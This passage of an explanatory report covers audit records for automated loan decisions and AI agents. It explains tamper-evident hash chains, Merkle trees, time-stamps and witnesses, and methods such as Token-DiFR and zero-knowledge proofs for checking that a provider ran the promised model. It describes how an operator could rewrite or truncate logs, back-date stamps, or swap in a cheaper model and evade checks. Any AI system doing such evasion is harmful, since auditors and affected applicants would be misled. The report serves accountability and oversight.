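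Chernov compared a prototype with the log of an admission controller, a program that receives one proposed change to a computer system and either admits or rejects it. He checked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone. An auditor could answer all six from the prototype's decision artifact, but only two from the admission log: whether the request got through, and why a rejected proposal failed. The log could not show which option the system used, what else it had considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed, or whether someone could derive the decision again from the record.

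The result rests on ten decisions, each between one acceptable and one unacceptable option. They concerned technical rules for running software, and nobody's loan or job depended on them. Chernov designed the system and also wrote the questions, several of which ask about alternatives that an admission controller never receives. The comparison mainly confirms that a record of a choice between options contains more information than a record of a yes or no.

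The sixth question is also easier than it sounds. To derive a decision again, Chernov took the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules, using the rankings and results stored in the same record. This worked all ten times, but it would have worked even if the stored rankings were wrong. The prototype's records also identified the request only by a reference, left out the circumstances, and mentioned rule versions only in error messages. They still scored six out of six because none of the questions tested whether the input was correct. A lender's record could pass the same test without containing the applicant's salary.

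Recording rejected alternatives is still useful. If the lender's system can offer a smaller loan, the applicant may reasonably ask whether the system evaluated a €10,000 loan and why it rejected that amount.

### When the system is an agent

The record for an agent is longer because the agent takes several actions to reach a result. Suppose the software company replaces its scoring product with an agent that fetches the credit file, uses another firm's service to verify the applicant's income, and enters the refusal in the lender's system. A record of only the first input and the final output would not show if the income service had failed twice and then returned a figure for only part of the year, which the agent accepted.

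Each call to an outside tool therefore needs its own entry, with the tool's version, the exact request and response, any errors or retries, and the identifier of the step that triggered the call. Tallam describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent. Existing systems for granting access typically keep only the most recent caller in the chain. The lender's log might then show that an account called "income-service" requested her data, but not who started the process or what authority they passed on.

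The order of steps matters because an agent can do something nobody authorised through actions that are each permitted. For example, it may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, but not to send those messages after reading the file. Tallam proposes controls that can narrow an agent's permissions or modify its request instead of just allowing or blocking it. Where such controls exist, the record should include what the agent asked for and what the control let through. Otherwise, a later reader may blame the agent for a request that the control had changed.

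A case that passes between firms needs an identifier that stays with it, so that the lender, the software company and the income service can later match their entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, instead of sharing everything, a firm could give its partners a signed pointer containing the location of its log, the entry number, and a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash of the content. In a dispute, the lender can then check that the entry the other firm produces is the one it pointed to in March. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and evidence, but it fails if the other firm has deleted the entry, so the contract should set a common retention period.

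*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warned that even a full list of steps may not reveal which one determined the outcome. Someone may still have to test the steps separately, and the recorded requests and responses make such tests possible.

### The draft logging standards

Two technical standards may eventually reduce the number of choices each firm has to make. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, which builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the European standard is meant to give firms a presumption of conformity. This means that once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider following the standard meets the parts of the Act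 it covers.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, includes the contents list for a 2025 draft of the international standard. The draft lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their results, signs of unwanted bias, and human oversight. It has separate sections on required information, recommended information and access by third parties. Another section covers faults in the logging component itself, which matter because missing entries can make it look as if there was nothing to record.

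CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the public preview of the European draft, lists sections on the events to log for each purpose in Article 12 and on remote biometric identification, along with requirements for storage, retention and privacy. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its system may find little in it about the fields the lender adds, such as the threshold and the officer's action.

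Neither standard can yet give a firm that presumption. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on the text. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the version for adoption in Europe as a final draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the other standard, about six months before the Act's rules start for systems like the lender's. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced special measures to make the AI Act standards available earlier, by the end of 2026. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, did reach the Official Journal in October, as Ingenieros.es'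 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

The free previews do not show whether a firm would have to record the raw input or the model version, how long it would have to keep logs, or what a third party could see. The preview of prEN 18229-1 breaks off in the definitions, and DIN's list for ISO/IEC 24970 contains only headings. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the full European draft from €90.50, and its *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the international one from €105.20. A lender can easily afford these prices, but it would be odd to expect a refused applicant to pay them. In November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

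### How much content to keep, and for how long

The lender can save the full content of each case, a redacted version, or only hashes with some basic details. A rough estimate shows that the choice depends little on the price of storage. It assumes that the lender makes 20,000 decisions a year and keeps two copies of each record for six years. For the full content of each application, it allows 3 megabytes (MB) for forms and bank statements, 0.2 MB for the credit file, and 0.1 MB for the instructions, extracted text and output. It allows 150 kilobytes (kB) for a redacted text version and 5 kB for hashes and basic details.

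| What the lender keeps | Per decision | Per year, one copy | Six years, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | 3.3 MB | 66 GB | 792 GB |
| Redacted text | 150 kB | 3 GB | 36 GB |
| Hashes and basic details | 5 kB | 0.1 GB | 1.2 GB |

Storing six years of full content would cost about €24 a month, assuming a price of €0.03 per gigabyte (GB) per month. The larger concerns are the cost of staff to secure and search the archive, and the damage if someone steals the bank statements of up to 120,000 people.

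Saving everything an agent sends to the model can take much more storage, because many agents resend the whole history of the task at every step. If an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 50 kB, saving each new piece once takes 2 MB, while saving the full text at every step takes 41 MB. At 20,000 decisions a year, the totals are 40 GB and 820 GB. The smaller archive is enough if it also records anything that the agent shortened or dropped from its history. Storing everything is even harder for cars. Eight cameras producing 1 MB a second each would fill about 29 GB an hour, so a manufacturer has good reason to save only the period around a crash and must decide beforehand what will trigger the recording.

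Storing only hashes protects privacy best but leaves the most questions unanswered. If the applicant still has the exact file she uploaded, the lender can compute its hash and confirm that this was the file it received. A new scan of the same paper statement would have a different hash, and nobody could tell from a hash that the system read €3,200 as €320. Hashing also does little to hide a short, predictable value unless the software mixes in a secret value first. Without one, a computer can hash every whole-euro salary up to €20,000 in a moment and look for the match.

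Redaction can remove the information in dispute. In the loan case, deleting names and account numbers would do little harm, but deleting all amounts would hide the mistake. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring descriptive data to raw text. That is good advice for monitoring a system as a whole, but it is poorly suited to a complaint about one misread figure.

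A lender can reduce the conflict by keeping its records in two layers. It would keep a small record for as long as someone can bring a claim. That record would hold the versions, score, threshold, routing and action, along with the few extracted figures that mattered most, such as income and debts. The lender would keep the full documents for a shorter time in a separate encrypted store and log every access to them. When someone complains, staff would immediately suspend deletion for that case, at the lender and at its suppliers.

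The shorter period makes it harder for the applicant to prove an error. If the lender deletes the documents after two years and she complains in the third, the lender can still show that the system used an income of €320, but she would have to find her own bank statement to prove that the figure was wrong. That seems acceptable for a salary, because people can usually get old statements from their bank. It is less fair for the credit file, which the lender should keep longer because she may never have seen the version that the system used.

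A lender needs records of its approvals as full as those of its refusals, even though people who get their loans rarely complain. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination will want to know how the system treated similar people who were approved, and the lender can't answer her without those records.

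## How to make changes to the records detectable

When the applicant complains in December, the lender and the software company hold almost all the records of what happened in March, and either may be at fault. Someone with access to the database could change the extracted income from €320 to €3,200, or add an entry for a second review that nobody did. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) contrasts digital files, which can be edited without leaving marks, with laboratory notebooks, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to tamper with an entry undetected.

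Storing the log with another company helps only if that company is neutral. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that the integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logging service rely on trusting the operator, and that this trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. The software company would be such an operator if it kept the log of its own system.

The usual remedy is a tamper-evident log, which lets people detect a later change but doesn't necessarily prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

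### Hashes and chains

The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of a record from March can therefore tell in December whether the record has changed.

A hash stored beside the record gives little protection, because whoever edits the record can also replace the hash. Separate hashes also don't reveal a missing record. A hash chain links the records by using each record's hash to calculate the next hash: Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the new record, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins them, and H is the hash function.

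Suppose the lender's log has four entries for the application. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Income read as €320, score 54 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Officer confirmed refusal | a94b | 5f20 |
| 4 | Letter sent | 5f20 | e886 |

In December, someone changes €320 to €3,200 in entry 2. A program checking the chain recomputes every hash in order. For entry 2 it gets 03d7 instead of a94b, so the check fails there. If the forger replaces a94b with 03d7, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still gives a94b as the previous hash, so the check fails at entry 3. Repairing entry 3 moves the failure to entry 4. Once the forger has repaired entry 4 too, the whole chain passes, but its last hash is no longer e886. Nobody will notice unless someone kept a copy of e886 where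 the forger could not change it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls which tools AI agents may use and includes a working chain of this kind. The system's checking program reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or an altered entry. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough access could rewrite the entire table, and that only a copy of the last hash kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

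Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the forger doesn't have to recompute anything. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that view a shared screen, reports that its check accepts an empty log or one that stops early. If the lender's log had a fifth entry noting that the second review was overdue, someone could delete it and the other four would still pass the check.

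### Merkle trees

Long chains are also cumbersome to check. To show that an entry belongs to a chain, the lender has to supply all the links between that entry and the last hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that these links could take up 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needs about 3 kB.

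To build a Merkle tree from the lender's four entries, a program first hashes each entry separately. It then hashes the results for entries 1 and 2 together, and does the same for entries 3 and 4. Finally, it hashes those two new results together to produce the root, which depends on every entry.

To prove that entry 2 belongs under the root, the lender supplies the entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The applicant's expert hashes entry 2, combines the result with the hash of entry 1, combines that with the hash for entries 3 and 4, and compares the final hash with the root. A proof for a log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more.

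Bayer, Haber and Stornetta explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) that a proof for N records takes log₂ N hashes, rounded up. The lender would make 100,000 decisions in five years. Since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, each proof would take 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. A chain of 100,000 records would need 50,000 hashes on average, or 1.6 MB. The lender could easily email the applicant the shorter proof, and it would not show her anyone else's application.

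A Merkle tree can also show that new entries were added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who has the old root needs just one more hash, covering the three new entries. Combining it with the old root gives the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

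Certificate Transparency records the certificates that identify secure websites in public logs, so a website's owner can notice when someone issues a certificate in the site's name without permission. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates, and engineers have adapted its tree structure for encryption keys and software modules. The method is therefore well tried, although mostly on public data rather than private loan files.

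### Signatures and time-stamps

Anyone can compute a root, so the lender should sign it. The lender creates the digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the applicant has a signed root from March, the lender can hardly deny having issued it. She must get the public key from a source she trusts, because a forger could supply a false signature along with a matching key.

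A signature stops outsiders from passing off a false log as the lender's, but the lender could still rewrite the log in December and sign a new root with a March date. A hacker who stole the signing key could do the same.

Schneier and Kelsey's design protects older entries against a hacker who takes over the logging machine. The machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it computes the next key from the current one and deletes the current one. A hacker who takes over at noon can't work backwards to the key for an entry made at eleven, but can write anything from noon onwards. The design gives a loan applicant little protection against the lender if the lender also owns the trusted computer.

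A time-stamp from an independent authority makes back-dating much harder. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a protocol in which the lender sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority adds the time and signs both without seeing the record itself. In December, the lender could not get a stamp dated March unless the authority cooperated. EU law presumes that the time on a "qualified" time-stamp is accurate (Better Regulation, *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, 2024).

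The stamp proves only that the data existed by that time. The lender might have written the record weeks after the events. It might also have had two conflicting versions stamped on the same day, because the authority does not compare them.

Haber and Stornetta also wanted to protect against a dishonest authority, so they proposed that each stamp include details of the previous client's request. A false stamp inserted later would then not match the stamps that other clients already held. They thought the only possible fraud was to prepare a long chain of fake stamps, but Mike Just described an easier fraud in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (1998). A client regularly has meaningless documents stamped and later, with the authority's help, replaces one of them with a back-dated document. The authority then attaches genuine new requests to the false branch, so anyone who checks the neighbouring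 stamps finds nothing wrong.

Time-stamps can also become unreliable as computers get faster or researchers find flaws in the methods behind them. Bayer and colleagues recommend stamping the document and its old certificate together with a newer method before the old one fails. They correct the 1991 paper, which had suggested renewing only the certificate. A lender that keeps records for many years should plan for these renewals.

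### Outside witnesses

A witness is an independent party that receives and keeps the lender's signed roots. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in a newspaper, because libraries would preserve copies in many places and nobody could alter them all.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a version for private logs. The lender would keep the log and regularly send a witness a checkpoint, a small signed summary that commits the lender to the log's whole history. If a checkpoint doesn't extend the last one the witness accepted, the witness must refuse it and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. The lender must also declare the maximum time between checkpoints, so the witness can notice a missing one.

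The interval between checkpoints determines how long someone has to change an entry before a witness holds a commitment to it. The officer confirmed the refusal at 10:02 UTC, so if the lender sends a checkpoint only at midnight UTC, that gap is nearly 14 hours. With hourly checkpoints, it is at most an hour plus any delay in reaching the witness. Checkpoints are so small that a lender has little reason to wait a whole day.

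A dishonest lender might still keep two logs, only one of which includes a second review, and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a Certificate Transparency log could give its users inconsistent views in this way. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a log. According to a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version, so one may still exist. More witnesses make the deception harder if they are independent and the applicant's expert consults them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it.

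The applicant could act as a witness herself. The lender could include a signed receipt for the decision record in her refusal letter, perhaps as a code she can scan. If the lender later produced a different record, or none, she would have the March receipt as evidence outside the lender's control. This safeguard seems cheap, but it wouldn't help the many people who throw such letters away.

### Saving the record before releasing the answer

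None of this helps if the record is lost before it reaches the disk. When a program saves a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to storage. If the lender's system sends the refusal during that interval and the power fails before the data is written, the applicant has her answer but the record is gone. The remaining chain still passes its check because it just ends one entry earlier. Without a receipt or other outside record, nobody could tell the crash from a deliberate deletion.

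The system can avoid this by waiting until the storage device confirms that it has the record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the delay this adds. An earlier paper on the same project claimed fast logging in the background, but the released prototype did not reproduce the claimed performance. Beshane rebuilt the prototype to return a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached storage.

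The main test ran on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four worker threads (parallel streams of requests) and 2,048-byte prompts. Each condition had 20 repetitions in random order, and each repetition had 200 warm-up requests and 1,000 measured ones. The table gives the median across repetitions.

| What the system did before answering | Median delay | 99th-percentile delay | Requests per second |
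|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the policy, kept no record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed a record but did not wait for storage | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Waited for the record's data to reach storage | 16.02 ms | 33.96 ms | 240 |
| Waited for the data and file details to reach storage | 16.01 ms | 29.70 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage cut the rate from about 27,193 to about 242 requests a second and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Part of that delay was queueing, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and about 32 with eight, while the rate hardly changed.

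The cryptography took little time by comparison. Putting 100,000 records into a Merkle tree and signing the root took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record's proof took about 4 microseconds. After a restart, the prototype took about a second to read, check and sort 100,000 records.

The wait is short enough for the lender. At 242 requests a second, its 20,000 decisions a year would take about 83 seconds in total, and no applicant would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A payment company screening thousands of purchases a second would need a different design. That company also shouldn't rely on these exact figures, because the test used one computer and a simple text-matching rule, with no AI model or network. The guarantee depends on the disk having actually saved the data when it reports a save. A second copy elsewhere is still necessary in case of fire or theft.

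### What an intact log leaves unproved

A log can pass every check for tampering and still contain false entries. Suppose the officer's software writes "bank statements reviewed" whenever she clicks "confirm", whether or not she opened them. The log would preserve that entry unchanged even if she never opened the statements. Mih warns producers not to present a witnessed log as evidence that its contents are accurate.

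*Mandato* (2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle roots and time-stamps to record the actions of AI agents. According to the paper, an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting its operator, but this can only apply to entries that the operator added. Mih accepts that a witness can't rule out that some records never entered the log, or that there is another, undisclosed log. Beshane notes that an operator can suppress records before sealing them under a signed root.

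An investigator can look for omissions by comparing the log with records from elsewhere. If the post room sent 412 refusal letters in March and the log has 409 refusals, three are missing. The lender can also design its system to make omissions less likely. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft, describes a new kind of website certificate that includes proof that it is in a log. The lender's software could similarly hold each letter until it has a receipt from the log. That would prevent accidental gaps, but not deliberate ones by people who control both the software and the log.

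The model's name in a record is another unverified statement. Beshane's prototype accepts the model identity and time that the calling software supplies, and its signature proves only that someone with the key signed them. If the software company switched to a cheaper model without updating the label, the log would carry the wrong name and still pass the signature check. Showing that a particular model produced the score of 54 requires other methods, such as running that model again.

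### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

The GDPR sometimes lets people have their data erased, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the content in the log and store the content elsewhere. The lender can then delete the bank statements without breaking the chain. aiAuthZ does something similar by clearing the encrypted content of old entries and adding a new entry to record the erasure. An investigator can still see that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

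Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove whole entries. The lender would label the important entries when it creates them and build the labels into the Merkle tree. It could later delete the rest and prove that it had kept every labelled entry.

The remaining hash may still count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, discusses the problem in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, the draft said that erasure could work if the data left on the blockchain did not directly identify the person and the organisation deleted any other data that could identify them indirectly. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes in the final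 version. The lender's private log isn't a blockchain, but the same reasoning suggests that deleting the bank statements is not enough if an application number in the log can still be matched to the applicant's name in another database.

Predictable data, such as a salary, is also easy to recover from its hash by guessing. Even hashing the whole decision record offers little protection if an attacker already knows everything in it except the salary. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the Spanish data protection authority gives the example of phone numbers, where knowing the country and the operator reduces the number of possibilities.

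The standard defence is a salt, a long random value that the software adds to each record before hashing it. The lender should store the salt with the content and delete both together, so that nobody can test guesses afterwards. The applicant would still need the salt to prove that her copy matches the hash, so the lender should give it to her with her receipt in March.

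## Re-running the system to check the recorded output

Even an intact log can contain a false entry, so someone has to check the recorded output in another way. One way is a replay, which means running the system again on the recorded input and comparing the new output with the recorded one. How much a match proves depends on the kind of system.

### Formulas and trained classifiers

A fixed scoring formula is the easiest system to re-run. Suppose the lender gave one point for each €100 of monthly income and five for each year in the applicant's job, and subtracted eight for an unpaid debt. An applicant with €3,200 a month, six years in the job and one unpaid debt scores 32 + 30 − 8 = 54, and anyone can repeat the sum on paper. If the re-run gives 62, the two calculations must differ somewhere. Someone may have used a fresh credit file that no longer lists the debt, or someone may have altered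 the record.

A match doesn't show that this formula was in force in March, since a dishonest lender could search in December for one that happens to give 54. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article that later work usually starts from, proposes that the decision-maker publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, similar to a hash, before making any decisions. The decision-maker can later prove that a particular decision followed from that rule, even if the rule stays secret. The article also considers lotteries, where people need to know that nobody picked the random numbers to favour someone.

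A machine-learned classifier is a program that has learned from past cases, such as repaid and unpaid loans, how to sort new ones. Most classifiers don't change after training, so the same input should give the same output, apart from small rounding differences between computers. One computer might calculate a probability of 0.5999998 and another 0.6000001. The examiner should decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore, then check whether a difference that small could have moved this applicant across the cut-off. A more likely cause of a mismatch is the code that prepares the data. If a newer version of that code fills in a missing job history differently, the same classifier will receive different numbers.

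### How chance enters a language model's answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

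where ℓᵢ is its logit. Suppose the model is about to write the applicant's score, and the only candidates are "54" with a logit of 2 and "61" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "54" about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and at 2 it is 62 per cent. At zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest logit.

The seed determines the random numbers used for each pick. With the same seed, or a temperature of zero, the model should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

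Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

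The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of requests in the applicant's batch can therefore change the rounding, but the other customers' text doesn't affect her score. The variation disappears on an idle machine. In a test by Thinking Machines, the same multiplication gave identical results all 1,000 times.

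The company then gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

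Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the answers diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and hardly at all after it. A system that writes only a two-digit score has few chances to diverge. If it first writes a page of reasoning about the applicant's finances, a changed word near the top could change the score at the end.

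Rounding is more likely to change some answers than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities for four models under varying batches. Rounding moved the probabilities noticeably when they lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The paper suggests that a single run may therefore be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is. This would take little effort in a dispute if the lender had saved the probabilities along with the score. A model that gave "54" a probability of 0.999 would probably have written it on any server, but if the probability was 0.5, the server load could have changed the score.

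### Making repeated runs identical

Thinking Machines also wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version.

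Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes that make answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second. It also slows every request, even when only one needs a repeatable answer. With one such request out of eleven, the total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens quickly in the ordinary way and then rechecks them in blocks of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, it goes back to that point and continues from the checked version. The customer sees only checked text. In the same eleven-request test, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second, because the other ten requests skipped the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the ordinary fast kernels always work on the same shape.

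The problem is not fully solved. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size and other details of how a server handles a request, such as whether it reuses work from an earlier request with the same opening, and found that the special modes in both vLLM and SGLang still produced mismatched logits. The paper presents its own system as a remedy. A lender that relies on a "deterministic" setting should test it under realistic load.

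If the whole set-up is repeatable, the check is simple. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one in which an outside auditor downloads the signed record, starts the same packaged copy of the software with the same driver, runs the request with the recorded seed, and compares the new answer's hash with the recorded one.

This only helps if the lender had such a mode switched on in March. Switching it on in December makes the replays match each other, but they could all differ from the original.

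### Comparing token by token

For ordinary systems, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that tolerates some rounding differences. It checks whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run, with the right settings. Honest providers get this wrong too. The paper describes a fault that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

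The version called Token-DiFR uses only the answer's text and the seed. It relies on a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds a random number to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and takes the token with the highest total. The test has five steps:

1. The provider generates the answer with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier sets up a trusted reference copy of the model with the promised settings.
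3. The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer into this copy together, which gives the logits for every position in one pass.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers that the seed produces and finds the token with the highest total. The score for that position is this total minus the total of the token the provider actually used.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier runs on honest systems.

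Suppose the reference copy gives "54" a total of 5.30, "61" a total of 5.25 and "72" a total of 2.10. If the recorded token is "54", its difference from the highest total is zero. If it is "61", the difference is 0.05, which slightly different rounding in March could explain. If it is "72", the difference is 3.20, which is far too large for rounding to explain. The third step improves on a plain replay because the reference copy always continues from the recorded text, so one early difference can't spoil the comparison for every token after it.

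The researchers tested three open models with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. They then deliberately introduced faults, including 4-bit quantisation, which saves money by storing the model's numbers with much less precision. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected this with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. A wrong seed was about as easy to detect. A subtler change, storing only the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

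The test did worse when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware. For one model, it could no longer reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0, although it could when both sides used the same set-up. Another popular software package, running the same model honestly, differed from the reference about as much as the working-memory fault did. Somebody has to decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable, because that can't be determined statistically.

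If the applicant's summary has 120 tokens, it is probably too short for a confident result. The lender makes about 385 decisions a week, so it could pool some 46,000 tokens from the week of her refusal. The pooled tokens would be good evidence of which model the software company ran that week, but they would not check her score in particular. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. However, it works only if the provider saved the snapshots in March, and they don't show that the model picked its tokens properly.

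Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the seed, and the provider's exact method of picking tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the seed or any hidden instructions. If the software company in the invented case built its product on a closed model, only the model's developer could run the test, and the developer has an interest in the result. Customers of an open model can check their provider with test questions at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. But Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could cheat by serving the good model only at temperature zero.

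### Audits and proofs for secret models

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that works without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to its full-precision model, as Kroll and colleagues suggested for decision rules. For each answer, the provider saves the logits and sends the customer a commitment to them. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals itself and demands proof for the answers it has received. The proof measures how far the saved logits are from those the committed model would produce.

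Saving the logits slowed the service by 1 per cent or less. Producing a proof in a protected area of an ordinary processor took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, but a provider needs to do this for only a few thousand of its billions of answers. With the false-alarm rate set very low, the audit caught a smaller substitute model in 42 to 99 per cent of single answers, but it caught a reduction in precision to 8 bits in only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent. The audit can therefore expose a provider that makes such changes regularly, but a clean result for one answer is weak evidence that the provider ran the right model. The provider may also delete the saved logits, so a complaint made nine months later could come too late for an audit.

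A cryptographic proof of inference can show, for a single answer, that a model with the committed weights produced that output from a given input. The recipient can check the proof without running the model, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. These proofs used to be far too slow for practical use. A model normally produces one token per pass, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, a system from 2024 needed 986 seconds of preparation and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

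Overhead has fallen a great deal since then. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. The two compare as follows, based on Solberg's account.

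| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default, or every token by a looser test | The whole answer, including the random picks |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Proving all of the lender's 20,000 decisions at that length would cost $1,280 a year, which is affordable. The lender could instead wait for a complaint and prove only the disputed answer, if someone had kept the weights, the input and the seed.

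The main weakness is that both systems prove the output of a substitute model. The substitute uses whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals, so the order of addition no longer affects the result, but some answers change. In Solberg's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the substitute's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof made in December can settle what the model produced in March if the software company was already running the substitute then, but if it was running the ordinary version, the proof concerns a different calculation.

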